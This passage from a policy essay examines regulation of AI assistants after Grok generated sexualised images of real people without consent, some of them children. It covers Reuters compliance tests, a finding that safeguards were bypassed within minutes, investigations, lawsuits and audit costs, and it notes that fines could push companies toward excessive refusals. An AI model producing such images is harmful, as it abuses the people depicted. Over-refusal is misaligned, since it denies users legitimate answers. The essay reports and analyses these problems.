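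The Reuters test is better evidence of what Grok would do when asked directly. The share of requests Grok complied with fell from 82% to 67% in two weeks, but a difference at least that large would arise about one time in ten if nothing had changed. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had altered the model. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. They did not ask for full nudity, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have refused more explicit requests.

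ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests, which suggests that the fault was avoidable in an image generator. Of the 1,625 abusive requests CIR analysed from a single hour on X, more than half used similar or repeated phrases with no purpose beyond undressing or degrading someone, so a simple filter could have stopped many of them. But filters need constant upkeep. On the day X introduced the paywall, CIR's analysts found two ways around its safeguards in 15 minutes.

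Some officials accepted the announcement before the tests were complete. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks, and Ofcom called the change "a welcome development" while continuing its investigation. The Commission said it would assess the changes carefully, and opened its own investigation into X on 26 January. Two days later, Reuters still got sexualised images for two-thirds of its requests. Regulators could have lifted each block only if the tool passed a test like this one, with a fixed set of requests to the website and the app as well as the public account.

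The formal cases have moved slowly. Ofcom had reached no finding on Grok as of an October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had discovered a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography on X. The company fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, but the fix concerned users' posts, not Grok's output. Ofcom then dropped that part of the investigation for the time being to concentrate on illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ask a court to block the service.

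The Commission's case was also unresolved in early December 2026. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, alleging that Musk's companies misled people about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful, which gives a court a more direct reason to order better safeguards. New Mexico has sued too, claiming that the companies ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*).

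### Cost

Audits and risk assessments are expensive, so requiring them of every company favours those that can best afford them. Suppose an audit costs €3 million. That is about two cents for each of ChatGPT's 159 million search users in the EU, but €10 each for an assistant with 300,000 users. The DSA largely avoids this problem by reserving its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million users in the EU, and Illinois's audit rule covers only developers of the most advanced models. But this also means that a small assistant can give dangerous answers without being audited.

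Enforcement also takes money and staff. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the new ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU a day after the ban began, though one day is too early to judge the law.

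### Box-ticking

Critics also worry that companies will produce the paperwork without improving their products. Companies that choose what to include in their risk reports can comply on paper while leaving out their most dangerous features. X's record supports this concern. Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk reports under the DSA assessed Grok, although Grok was part of the service or closely connected to it. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

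Vergnolle proposes enforcing the duty more strictly, starting with a clear rule that platforms can't leave out integrated services. A bad report can also become evidence against the company that wrote it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements, objects that the risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly assessments and that Meta gave users inadequate tools for reporting the advertisements. But the Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings in December 2026, and an assistant might be updated a dozen times in that period.

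Outside auditors don't remove the problem if the company pays them. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors will protect their reputations, and points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving those books, and its collapse came too late to help Enron's investors. That is a reason to let a public authority choose the auditor or repeat part of the audit. For assistants, the authority could cheaply repeat part of it by asking a sample of the auditor's questions again.

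### State pressure on speech

Musk called British moves against Grok an excuse for censorship. The objection is weak here because the images showed real people without their consent, and some showed children. Other assistants refused the same requests and remained useful for other purposes. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) treats the episode as an argument for international regulation.

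The objection is stronger when a government can decide which political answers are unlawful. China's measures require both a reasonable complaints procedure and answers that stay within official limits, and a company can't easily adopt one without the other. Democracies can create similar pressure less openly, because fines and lawsuits over harmful answers give companies a reason to refuse too much.

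Regulators can reduce this danger by ordering companies to test for problems, disclose them and fix them, without telling companies which opinions an assistant may express. They could also count wrongful refusals in the same tests as harmful answers and, as Meta's Oversight Board has urged, require companies to publish government requests to change what an assistant says. Governments can also press for less regulation. Vergnolle notes that the US administration is pushing Europe to scale back enforcement of the DSA, and thinks that if the Commission can't act over child abuse images, it has little hope of acting on disinformation.
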